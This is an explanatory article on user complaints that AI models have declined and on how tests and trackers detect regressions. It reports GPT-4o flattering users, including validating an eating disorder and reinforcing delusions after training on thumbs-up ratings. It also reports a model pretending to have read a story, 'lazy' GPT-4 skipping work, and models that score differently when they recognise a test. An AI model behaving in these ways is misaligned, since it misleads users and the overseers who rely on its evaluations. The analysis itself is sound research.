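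OpenAI then released a new version in January 2024 that was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", according to its *New embedding models and API updates*. This strongly supports what users said they saw, but it does not establish the cause or when the problem began.

Blind votes seemed to contradict the users. GPT-4 Turbo, the model released that November, had the highest rating on Chatbot Arena, 64 points above the June version. In *How does GPT-4 Turbo do so well?*, a user called endolith asked why, given the "broad consensus" that the model was a downgrade, and guessed that Arena's prompts were unlike those people used in ChatGPT. The later ratings support this guess. The version that users called lazy scored 1251, and the one meant to fix it scored 1248. Either the fix did little or Arena's voters rarely set tasks long enough for a model to skip part of the work.

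### Claude in April and August 2024

In August 2024 a Reddit user wrote that Claude had "absolutely got dumbed down", quickly forgot tasks and struggled with basic coding, and many others agreed. The user blamed the web interface. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation "does not show any widespread issues" and that the company had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or its inference pipeline, the software that runs it. Anthropic had also denied similar complaints in April, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024), and some users later said that performance had returned to normal.

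Albert gave a specific reply but did not mention the product layer, where the post's author suspected the fault was. The reply also did not rule out a fault that was real but not widespread, as the routing error of August 2025 was at first.

| Complaint wave | What the company said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, May–July 2023 | The API model had not changed since March; ChatGPT was always changing; no version was "dumber" | The March and June versions in the API, but not earlier versions of ChatGPT |
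| "Lazy" GPT-4, late 2023 | No update since 11 November; any change was unintended | Dated versions in the API, but not ChatGPT as it was in October |
| Claude, April 2024 | Denied a decline | API answers, if they had saved earlier ones to compare |
| Claude, August 2024 | No widespread issues; no change to the model or inference pipeline | The same, plus the system prompts that Anthropic began to publish |

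### The BridgeBench claim of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, the team that makes the BridgeBench coding tests, said that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a test for hallucinations (invented facts) had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth.

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that BridgeMind's first run had six tasks and its second had 30 (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). On the six tasks in both runs, Claude scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second. Calcraft traced most of that small difference to a single invented fact, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs to see how much the score varied by chance.

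Most of the 15-point drop must therefore have come from the 24 new tasks. If every task counts equally, an average of 68.3% over all 30 tasks and 85.4% on the original six implies about 64% on the new ones. This is approximate, because BridgeMind reported "accuracy" and Calcraft a "score", which may not be the same measure. Their figures differ even for the first run, at 83.3% and 87.6%. Whatever the exact number, the average fell mostly because the new tasks were harder, which is not evidence that the model got worse.

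Claude Code had three faults that spring, but they do not support the claim. According to Anthropic's dates, none of them was active on 12 April, and none affected programs that used the API directly, as many benchmarks do. If BridgeMind ran its test through Claude Code, and did the first run before 7 April, while the lower default effort was still in place, the faults should have lowered the first score, not the second.

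BridgeMind's evidence was bad, even though many people who shared it had good reason to be unhappy with Claude Code. Calcraft's rebuttal showed only that this comparison did not reveal a decline. Anyone who concluded from it that all the complaints were imaginary would have been shown to be wrong within two weeks.

### How users can see a decline that did not happen

Users can sincerely believe that a model has become worse when it hasn't changed. Models choose their words partly at random, and this variation alone will convince some users. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice each, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, even with the randomness set low.

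Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a constant failure rate of 10% and that a million people each give it 20 tasks a week. In any week, about 43,000 of them will see five or more failures, a failure rate at least two and a half times the true one. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, forums will receive about 430 honest complaints that week. People who had an unusually good week have little reason to post. But chance alone produces a steady level of complaints, so a sudden increase needs a further explanation.

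Some of these complaints may arise because people set harder tasks as they come to trust a model. If the model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a user whose share of hard tasks grows from 10% to 40% will see its success rate fall from 91.5% to 81%. The BridgeBench dispute shows how this can happen in a benchmark, but whether it explains complaints from ordinary users is conjecture.

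The explanation that users complain because the novelty has faded is popular, but it is also conjecture. Welinder suggested it, and Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws "now that the novelty has worn off" than that the model had become weaker.

The study in which Arena's voters grew harsher towards unchanged models is better evidence for rising expectations. Later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones, which Welinder's hypothesis about heavy use cannot explain because newcomers had not yet used the site. They may have tried better models elsewhere or read about them. The study observed voters without manipulating their expectations, so it cannot show which.

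Other people's posts may also shape what users notice and remember. In April 2026, according to VentureBeat, a widely shared post on X said someone had measured how much "dumber" Claude had become and put the drop at 67%. The number matches the estimated fall in the length of Claude's reasoning in the analysis of 6,852 sessions, but reasoning length does not measure the quality of answers. Someone who has just read such a post may take an ordinary mistake as confirmation and may remember last month's answers as better than they were. News coverage did increase complaints about Toyotas, but applying this to AI users is conjecture. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of users that an unchanged model had just been updated, then comparing the two groups' ratings.

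### Why nobody can calculate a hit rate

The six waves of complaints can't give a reliable estimate of predictive value, meaning how often such a wave is right. Anthropic confirmed defects in 2025 and 2026, and the four earlier waves remain unconfirmed, which gives two out of six, or 33%. The figure rises to 50% if we count "lazy" GPT-4, whose symptom OpenAI accepted, and to 100% if all the unconfirmed waves had real causes that nobody published. Even if every verdict were correct and the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% figure would run from about 4% to 78%.

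We know about these six waves of complaints because they were loud enough to attract journalists or a reply from the company, so they are far from a random sample. If another 30 smaller waves faded without anyone finding a defect, the share with a confirmed defect would be two out of 36, or 6%. The confirmed share could also be too low, since a company can find a fault and fix it quietly, leaving the complaints looking unfounded.

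Developers also decide which complaints to investigate and which findings to publish. They probably look hardest when many paying customers are angry, so widespread complaints are more likely to be confirmed, even if less common ones are right just as often. Outsiders see only the published results. In August 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, while reporting one that was real. After Anthropic's second account, Willison (2026) wrote that the latest complaints were "grounded in real problems". Both remarks were reasonable, but neither was based on a count of complaints.

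Some cases would be hard to score even with full information. In spring 2026 a user analysed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that Claude Code had begun to keep recently processed text for five minutes instead of an hour, which used up subscribers' allowances faster. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic confirmed making a change on 6 March but denied that it was a regression. The user was right about the change, but whether it was a defect depends on what the product was supposed to do.

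A trustworthy figure would need a record that nobody outside the companies can compile today:

- **Complaints:** a definition of a wave, fixed in advance and applied to every product every week, so that small waves and quiet weeks are counted too.
- **Changes:** a dated log of every change to the model, serving system and product layer, with the share of users it reached.
- **Investigations:** the same checks after every wave and in a random sample of quiet weeks, by people who do not know which is which.
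- **Verdicts:** published results for every case, including those where investigators found nothing or could not tell, with separate scores for the symptom, the trend and the cause.

Without data from the quiet weeks, we could calculate the predictive value of a wave but not its sensitivity or false alarm rate. The record would also take time to become useful. Even if it contained 50 waves and investigators confirmed a defect in 20, the estimated predictive value would be 40%, give or take 14 percentage points.

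## When user ratings caused the defect: flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people far more than the old one. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a cause, which it never did for the complaints of 2023. Part of the cause was users' thumbs-up ratings, which had helped make the model flatter them. Complaints from users then helped expose the problem.

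The usual name for this behaviour is sycophancy, and it went beyond compliments. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

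### What OpenAI changed and what its checks found

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

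An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Training set-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% main signal, 30% user ratings | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same, after another change lifts the flattering answer's rating to 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

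Adding the ratings alone leaves the honest answer ahead. The other change would make no difference without the ratings, but with them it puts the flattering answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The company trusted the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

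The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because, much like the training, it could not reliably distinguish better answers from answers that users liked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks should get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better.

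OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had expected the change to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes said too little about it. By Sunday the company had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

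Complaints could therefore have given at most four days' warning before the rollback began. Several journalists had contacted Willison about the problem by 30 April. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but its accounts do not show how much their complaints mattered compared with its internal signals.

### Ratings and reports

Companies often use "user feedback" to mean both ratings, which record whether a user liked an answer, and reports, which describe something the user thinks is wrong. In the case of GPT-4o, the ratings favoured flattery, while the reports described it as a problem.

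Someone with an eating disorder might have given the reply about hunger a thumbs-up. OpenAI would have learned from the click that the answer pleased somebody. A screenshot of the same conversation lets other people judge the answer, including those who don't share the user's wish to hear it. In this case the user was pretending to have an eating disorder, so the report was a small test that anyone with a ChatGPT account could repeat.

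Thumbs-down clicks are more useful than thumbs-up clicks for finding faults, and OpenAI says they usually mean something went wrong. A thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer has no faults, since people may click it because the answer is correct or because it agrees with them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the user was in the wrong, then saw an AI answer that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model.

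| Effect of flattery on average ratings | Conflict they read about | Conflict from their own life |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments recorded what people said they would do and did not check whether they later apologised to anyone. But the results show directly that an answer can earn a better rating while making its reader's judgement worse.

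Users probably complained in April because the flattery became so blatant, and so suddenly, that they noticed it. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Flattery at that level is common across the industry and may draw few complaints because users have nothing better to compare it with. A wave of complaints is more likely to reveal a sudden increase in flattery than a high but steady level of it.

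### Why averages hide harm that users enjoy

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users rate 10,000 conversations and approve of the old model in 80% of them. They approve of the new model in 84% of 9,990 ordinary conversations, but in the other ten it encourages someone to stop taking medicine they need. The new model's overall approval is 83.9% if all ten people are angry and 84.0% if all ten are delighted, so it scores comfortably higher than the old model either way.

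A company could find the ten angry users by reading the conversations that got a thumbs-down, but the ten delighted users are much harder to find because their ratings look like successes. A larger test would only make the company more certain that people preferred the new model.

Some evidence suggests that this also happens outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so this finding is unfavourable to their employer.

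They also found about 50 cases in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated, and apparently acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In another 50 or so cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it at once. Users who regretted sending a message might well complain, but those who still hold the false beliefs think Claude helped them and would be more likely to recommend it.

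### Measuring flattery before a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. Choosing one is harder than it sounds, because different tests can disagree about the same model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three of them on three small open models at every stage of training. These are the results for one of the models, Tülu 3:

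| What the test counts as flattery | After training on example answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Validating the user or avoiding direct guidance when giving advice | 74.5% | 74.0% |

Later training appeared to reduce flattery in the first test and increase it in the second, so a developer who ran only one test would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. The April update caused most of its harm in personal conversations, so a test of whether the model sticks to the right answer in mathematics might have missed the problem.

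Yang and colleagues also dispute the common view that models learn to flatter mainly from human preferences. They compared each model before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training raised the flattery score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery came earlier, from the original training text and the example answers that developers had chosen.

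This does not contradict OpenAI's explanation. GPT-4o may have acquired most of its ordinary flattery early in training, and the flattery may still have become much worse when OpenAI added a new signal. None of the three models in the study was trained on clicks from users of a live product. The study does suggest that a good deal of flattery would remain if thumbs-up data were removed.

### The protests when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

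On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from these months. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

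Some of these people described plain errors in GPT-5, not just a preference for GPT-4o. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction reported that GPT-5 invented things twice in one session and then pretended to have read a story it had not. An English-language comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. People who had built their work around GPT-4o also lost a tool they depended on when it vanished without warning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found this kind of practical dependence in about 13% of posts from the first days of the protest.

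The evidence that users were expressing a preference rather than reporting a defect is that many wrote about GPT-4o as a companion. Lai found emotional attachment in about 27% of the 1,482 posts, twice the share that described practical dependence. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to encourage less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o, so its cooler manner was at least partly intended. A product that behaves as its maker intended can still be defective if it puts people at risk, but users' dislike of its tone does not show such a risk.

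The preference reading fits more of the posts, but not the whole movement. OpenAI can check a report of an invented fact or a missing conversation, even if the person reporting it also misses the old model. Many posts belong in neither group because users were objecting to OpenAI taking away a choice they had paid for, and no test of GPT-5 could settle a complaint about that decision.

Some users also complained, with reason, that ChatGPT ignored the model they had selected. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Users could therefore be right that the model had changed, but the change was a deliberate safety measure rather than a fault.

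The posts are also evidence about GPT-4o. A user who writes that a model is their only source of comfort means it as praise, but a developer should also read it as a possible sign of dependence. After April, OpenAI had particular reason not to treat users' affection for GPT-4o as proof that the model was good for them.

We can't easily tell how many users felt this way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted almost ten times each on average, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a broader sample, covering every substantial post on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the week after the launch. It found 1,332 posts complaining about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 406 of these (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the model. By OpenAI's count,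 only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or emotional matters. The change may have hurt emotionally engaged users more than others, or those users may be more inclined to post.

### What Reddit users complain about

Most complaints about chatbots are not about flattery or attachment. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The posts came from 51 forums and dated from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model identified each risk that a user mentioned and assigned it to one of seven categories from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It chose the right category 87% of the time on 200 entries that the researchers had also labelled by hand.

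| Risk category | Share of reported risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Invented sources, misunderstood requests |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | Unclear features, unanswered feedback |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Outages, safeguards that are easy to bypass |
| Safe | 6.4% | Dangerous advice, emotional over-reliance |
| Fair | 4.5% | Stereotypes |
| Privacy | 3.9% | Conversations used for training |
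| Explainable and interpretable | 1.2% | No clear reason for an answer |

Relative to their total numbers of complaints, ChatGPT drew more than expected about safety and fairness, Gemini about privacy, and Claude about security and resilience, particularly unstable service.

Li and colleagues argue that users mostly want the chatbot to work, while laboratory researchers pay much more attention to bias, privacy and explaining how a model reaches its answers. Li and colleagues did not sort laboratory studies into the same categories and count them, so the size of this gap is unknown. But the difference is plausible, because anyone can see that a chatbot has cited an article that does not exist, while a user who gets a biased answer rarely sees what the chatbot would have told someone else.

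For the same reason, the table can't be used to rank the problems by how common or serious they are. It gives each category's share of complaints, and nobody knows how many conversations went well. As with reports of drug side effects, one category's share can rise just because complaints about another fall. The study also used only top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that other Reddit users found interesting or funny.

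Labelling errors matter most in the small categories. Explainability accounts for 1.2% of the 32,302 mentions, or about 400. If the language model had mislabelled 1% of the other mentions as explainability, about 320 of those 400 would be errors.

Flattery is especially likely to go unreported because people who enjoy it see nothing to report. A few users did notice it, including one who wrote that ChatGPT helps people "justify maladaptive behaviors".

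### Reports of psychological harm

In the spring of 2025, people began to describe relatives and partners whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *Rolling Stone* published several of these accounts in May. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the same month, noted that the pattern predated the April update, though the update had made it much worse, and that nobody knew how often it happened. Sharma and colleagues later found that fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This figure measures risk within a single conversation, not how many people were harmed, and it may not hold for ChatGPT.

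Such accounts often come from someone other than the user. This is a strength here because a person with a delusion is unlikely to report it as a fault in the chatbot, but a partner may notice that something is wrong.

Dai and colleagues asked whether Reddit posts could have given an earlier warning. They analysed 137,154 posts from three years and found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They then ran the posts in order through a monitoring program that used only the posts available at each point. The program raises an alert when a chosen topic grows by more than a set margin, with at most a 10% chance of any false alert. It would have flagged the growth in posts about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattery update.

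When the researchers chose that topic, they already knew it had turned out to matter. The program would have flagged posts thanking ChatGPT at about the same time, and few people would have seen a danger in those. When it used the topics it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it raised no alert about therapy. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in a safety document in August 2024.

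An alert in October would also have pointed to growing use of ChatGPT, not to a defect. Many of the posts were grateful. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A team that searched only for complaints would have missed most of these stories. The sensible response to the alert would have been to read the conversations people were praising and test how the model treated someone in distress.

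## How tests detect that a model has become worse, and what they miss

When users complained that a model had become worse, developers often replied that their tests showed no decline. The value of that reply depends on how small a decline the tests could detect and whether the tests ran the product the way customers use it.

### Why comparing two averages is weak

The obvious check is to run the old and new versions on the same evaluation and compare their average scores. But even an unchanged model's results vary from run to run. A developer can set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so in theory it should always give the same answer to the same prompt.

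Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chips, the software and how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran the same command twice on 25,282 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at temperature zero. About 330 results (1.3%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the average score moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Using different serving software, older chips or fewer chips changed 2.4% to 2.8% of results. The variation can be much larger for models that reason at length before answering. The paper cites earlier work that found differences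 of up to nine points from changes that should have had no effect.

### Counting the tasks that flipped

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, therefore compare the two versions task by task. A task that both versions pass, or both fail, provides no evidence about which is better. The test counts only the losses, b, where the old version succeeded and the new one failed, and the gains, c, where the reverse happened. Its central quantity is the share of flips that are losses:

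b / (b + c)

If neither version is better, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses, b, should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The developer calculates the probability of getting at least b heads and, if it is below 5%, concludes that the new version is worse. This is a one-sided form of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947.

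Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks flip. If 65 are losses and 35 are gains, the score falls by three percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for this, because a fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 0.2% of the time. If 55 are losses and 45 are gains, the score falls by one percentage point, and a fair coin gives 55 or more heads about 18% of the time.

The paper applied the test to compressed (quantized) versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

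| Change to the model | Results that flipped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Probability of such a fall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.3% | −0.02 | 63% |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 | 60% |
| 8-bit numbers in attention and its cache | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.002% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | Practically zero |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of flips, but only the third has a significant excess of losses. A developer who ignored any fall of less than two points would have missed that excess. One who rejected any model with more than 5% of its results flipped would have wrongly rejected the model in the second row.

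The test also exposed a probable software bug. A version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B compressed to 4 bits scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The compressed model did much better when the researchers spot-checked it with other software, so they suspect that the serving software caused the low score, rather than the compression.

The smallest drop the researchers detected was 0.3 points, in another compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 20,282 tasks, which must have produced roughly 450 losses and 390 gains. If compression had no effect, an excess of losses this large would occur 2.5% of the time. This is modest evidence, because the paper reports 17 comparisons, any of which could look this bad by luck. But the same kind of compression clearly harmed the smaller model, which makes a small real drop more plausible here.

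### How small a drop a test can find

A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a decline that mattered. The paper gives an approximation for this probability, which statisticians call power:

chance of detection = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/f))

Here δ is the true drop, N is the number of tasks and f is the share that flip. Φ(x) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below x, and t is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With 1,000 tasks and 10% flips, √(N/f) is 100, so the chance of detecting a drop of three points (δ = 0.03) is 1 − Φ(1.645 − 3), or 91%.

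| True drop | Paired test, 1,000 tasks | Averages treated as independent, same 1,000 tasks | Paired test, 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 91% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 points | 64% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 point | 26% | Under 1% | 72% |

The middle column shows the results when a developer has paired data but treats the two scores as independent. For a model that gets about half the tasks right, this overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. A drop would then have to reach 3.7 points to count as significant, compared with about 1.6 points in the paired test.

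Tests also lose statistical power when answers vary more. On one benchmark, Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.3, and about 20% of results flipped on each run. At that rate, the chance of detecting a three-point drop with 1,000 tasks falls from 91% to 68%. Customers generally use models with some randomness, so a test that uses their settings needs more tasks or repeated runs.

Developers can save money by dropping questions that never flip. The researchers ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 gave the same result every time. Removing such questions cut the benchmark by almost half and kept 89% of the flips caused by one type of compression. The shorter test is suited to detecting small, general losses of precision, but would be a risky way to look for unknown bugs. A fault that puts stray characters into simple answers might show up mainly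 on the easy questions the developer had removed.

Developers usually run several benchmarks, and a fault may damage only one of them. Pooling the flips from all the benchmarks works best when the decline is widespread, while looking at the benchmark with the most significant drop works best when the damage is local. The paper recommends running both tests, along with a third that combines the benchmarks' separate results, and raising an alarm if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in the paper's simulations.

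### Faults that affect only some sessions

Even a paired test can easily miss a severe fault if it affects a small share of sessions. If a bug hits 5% of sessions and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, the overall success rate falls by one point. The paired test with 1,000 tasks would detect that drop only 26% of the time.

If customers run a million sessions a day, however, the bug affects 50,000 of them and causes 10,000 extra failures. If the usual failure rate is 20%, it doubles to 40% in the affected sessions. Thousands of users could notice a serious decline on the same day that the developer's test, even when run and analysed correctly, shows no significant change.

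Even the 26% figure assumes that affected sessions are as common in the evaluation as in real use. If the bug appears only under a condition that the evaluation never creates, the chance of an alarm is 5%, the same as with no bug. One such bug made Claude Code forget its reasoning after an hour of inactivity.

Running 50 tasks, all in affected sessions, is more useful than running 1,000 ordinary ones. If 30% of the results flip, the formula gives a more than 80% chance of detecting the 20-point drop. However, the developer has to know which condition to test.

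### Other blind spots

Developers sometimes test a different build from the one they sell. Many Anthropic staff, for example, used an internal version of Claude Code. Evaluations also leave out behaviour that nobody thought to score. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o, for instance, did not score flattery.

Many benchmarks score a single answer to a single question, whereas users hold conversations. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added context that a real conversation might contain to four benchmarks covering mathematics, health advice and harmful requests. In some versions, a simulated user first mentioned their native language or health insurance. In others, the prompt included a misleading remark, such as a note that the area in a geometry problem was 0. The underlying question stayed the same, but performance across nine models fell considerably on three of the four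 benchmarks.

One of the study's main measures is the share of correct answers that become wrong after the change. Some would become wrong through ordinary variation between runs, so this figure overstates the effect of the conversation unless we also count wrong answers that become correct. Kondrup and colleagues report both. They did not compare models before and after an update, but their results make it plausible that an update could worsen a model's answers in conversation while barely changing its single-question scores.

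A model may also behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, found that the accuracy of older, smaller models can fall sharply when they have reason to treat the result as having consequences for them. If the old and new versions react to tests in the same way, comparing them cancels out much of the effect. But if the new version recognises tests more often, its score can change even though its behaviour towards customers has not, or stay the same even though that behaviour has become worse.

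### Trackers that repeat tests every day

Several public websites now rerun tasks on commercial models and plot the results. They are useful mainly because they have results from before users began complaining, which nobody had for ChatGPT in spring 2023. Their main weakness is that most can afford to run only a few tasks.

MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the changes it needs to see before calling a result significant:

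| Tasks | Period | Change needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | ±13.8 |
| 350 | One week | ±4.8 |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | ±2.3 |

A real drop of five points would cross the daily threshold on only about one day in ten. The monthly figure is much more sensitive, but users may have been complaining for weeks by the time it shows the drop.

Checking every day also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 79% chance of at least one "significant" result in 30 days, and a 53% chance of at least one apparent decline. A tracker that checked every four hours would raise about 110 false alarms a year for each model. Someone who waits for a bad day to post a screenshot can therefore nearly always find one, even if the model hasn't changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5%, a tracker with 50 daily tasks would have to ignore changes smaller than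 about 22 points.

In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a drop of about four points over the past month, and programmers argued about it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread copied by frontpage. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, 30 to 60 times as many runs as the tracker did. Another commenter said the tracker seemed to allow for chance variation in the new score but not in the baseline. If the baseline covered as many tasks as the month, the monthly threshold should have been about 3.3 points instead of 2.3. The four-point drop exceeds both thresholds, so this objection does not rule out a real decline. The graph started on 8 January and may also have begun with unusually good results.

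Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team then wrote in the thread that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The fault was probably too brief to explain the tracker's alarm. Three bad days would lower a three-week average by four points only if each were about 28 points below normal, which is twice the daily threshold. One commenter instead described small movements up and down. Shihipar also said that such software is hard to evaluate because people use it for many different tasks, and that the team had added evaluations to catch this fault.

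Is It Nerfed also reruns tasks, and exbarboss (2025), who posts the site's updates, reported a failure rate of about 37% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for the newer Sonnet 4.5. The nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance if each model attempted at least 230 separate tasks. Even then, it would show only that the newer model did worse on this site's tasks. The update also mentioned an improvement over the previous 12 hours, but chance easily produces such short-term changes.

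Another tracker, aistupidlevel.info, runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, or 294 attempts a day. The repetition makes the estimates for those seven tasks more precise, but it doesn't measure how well a model does the other things people use it for. The site also records which version of the tests produced each score, which guards against the mistake in the BridgeBench comparison, where the later run included new tasks.

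Trackers also differ in which faults they can detect, depending on how they connect to the model. According to its *About & Methodology*, LLM Weather Report sends each prompt as a single API call, with no tools and no earlier conversation, so that a change in the score points to the model and not to the software around it. It therefore can't detect faults in an app, such as the three in Claude Code in spring 2026. MarginLab runs Claude Code itself, so it can detect some of these faults, but a falling score doesn't show whether the model, the serving system or the app is responsible.

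### Asking the crowd instead

Crowd ratings cover what small task sets leave out, such as long sessions, unusual projects and the app itself. Is It Nerfed has a crowd rating called "Vibe Check" alongside its measured scores. Claude Code already asks users how a session is going, but only Anthropic sees the totals (Benenson, 2026, *Introducing*). Code Canary collects developers' ratings of their own coding sessions and publishes them on a dashboard, which is meant to give the public similar data.

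These ratings share the weaknesses of other user reports, including self-selection and the influence of viral complaints. In the Hacker News thread, a developer of a consumer AI product described announcing improvements that, by mistake, had not yet gone live. Users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes users' opinions changing without any change to the product.

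Blind votes between two answers, as on Chatbot Arena, avoid some of these problems because rising standards affect both answers alike. But the site needs access to both versions, and companies rarely keep an old version of an app available. Small changes also take many votes to detect. If people prefer the old version 52% of the time, it takes about 3,900 direct votes between the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even that many votes are of little help if the fault appears only after an hour of work in an app that the site does not use.

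### Checking which model is running

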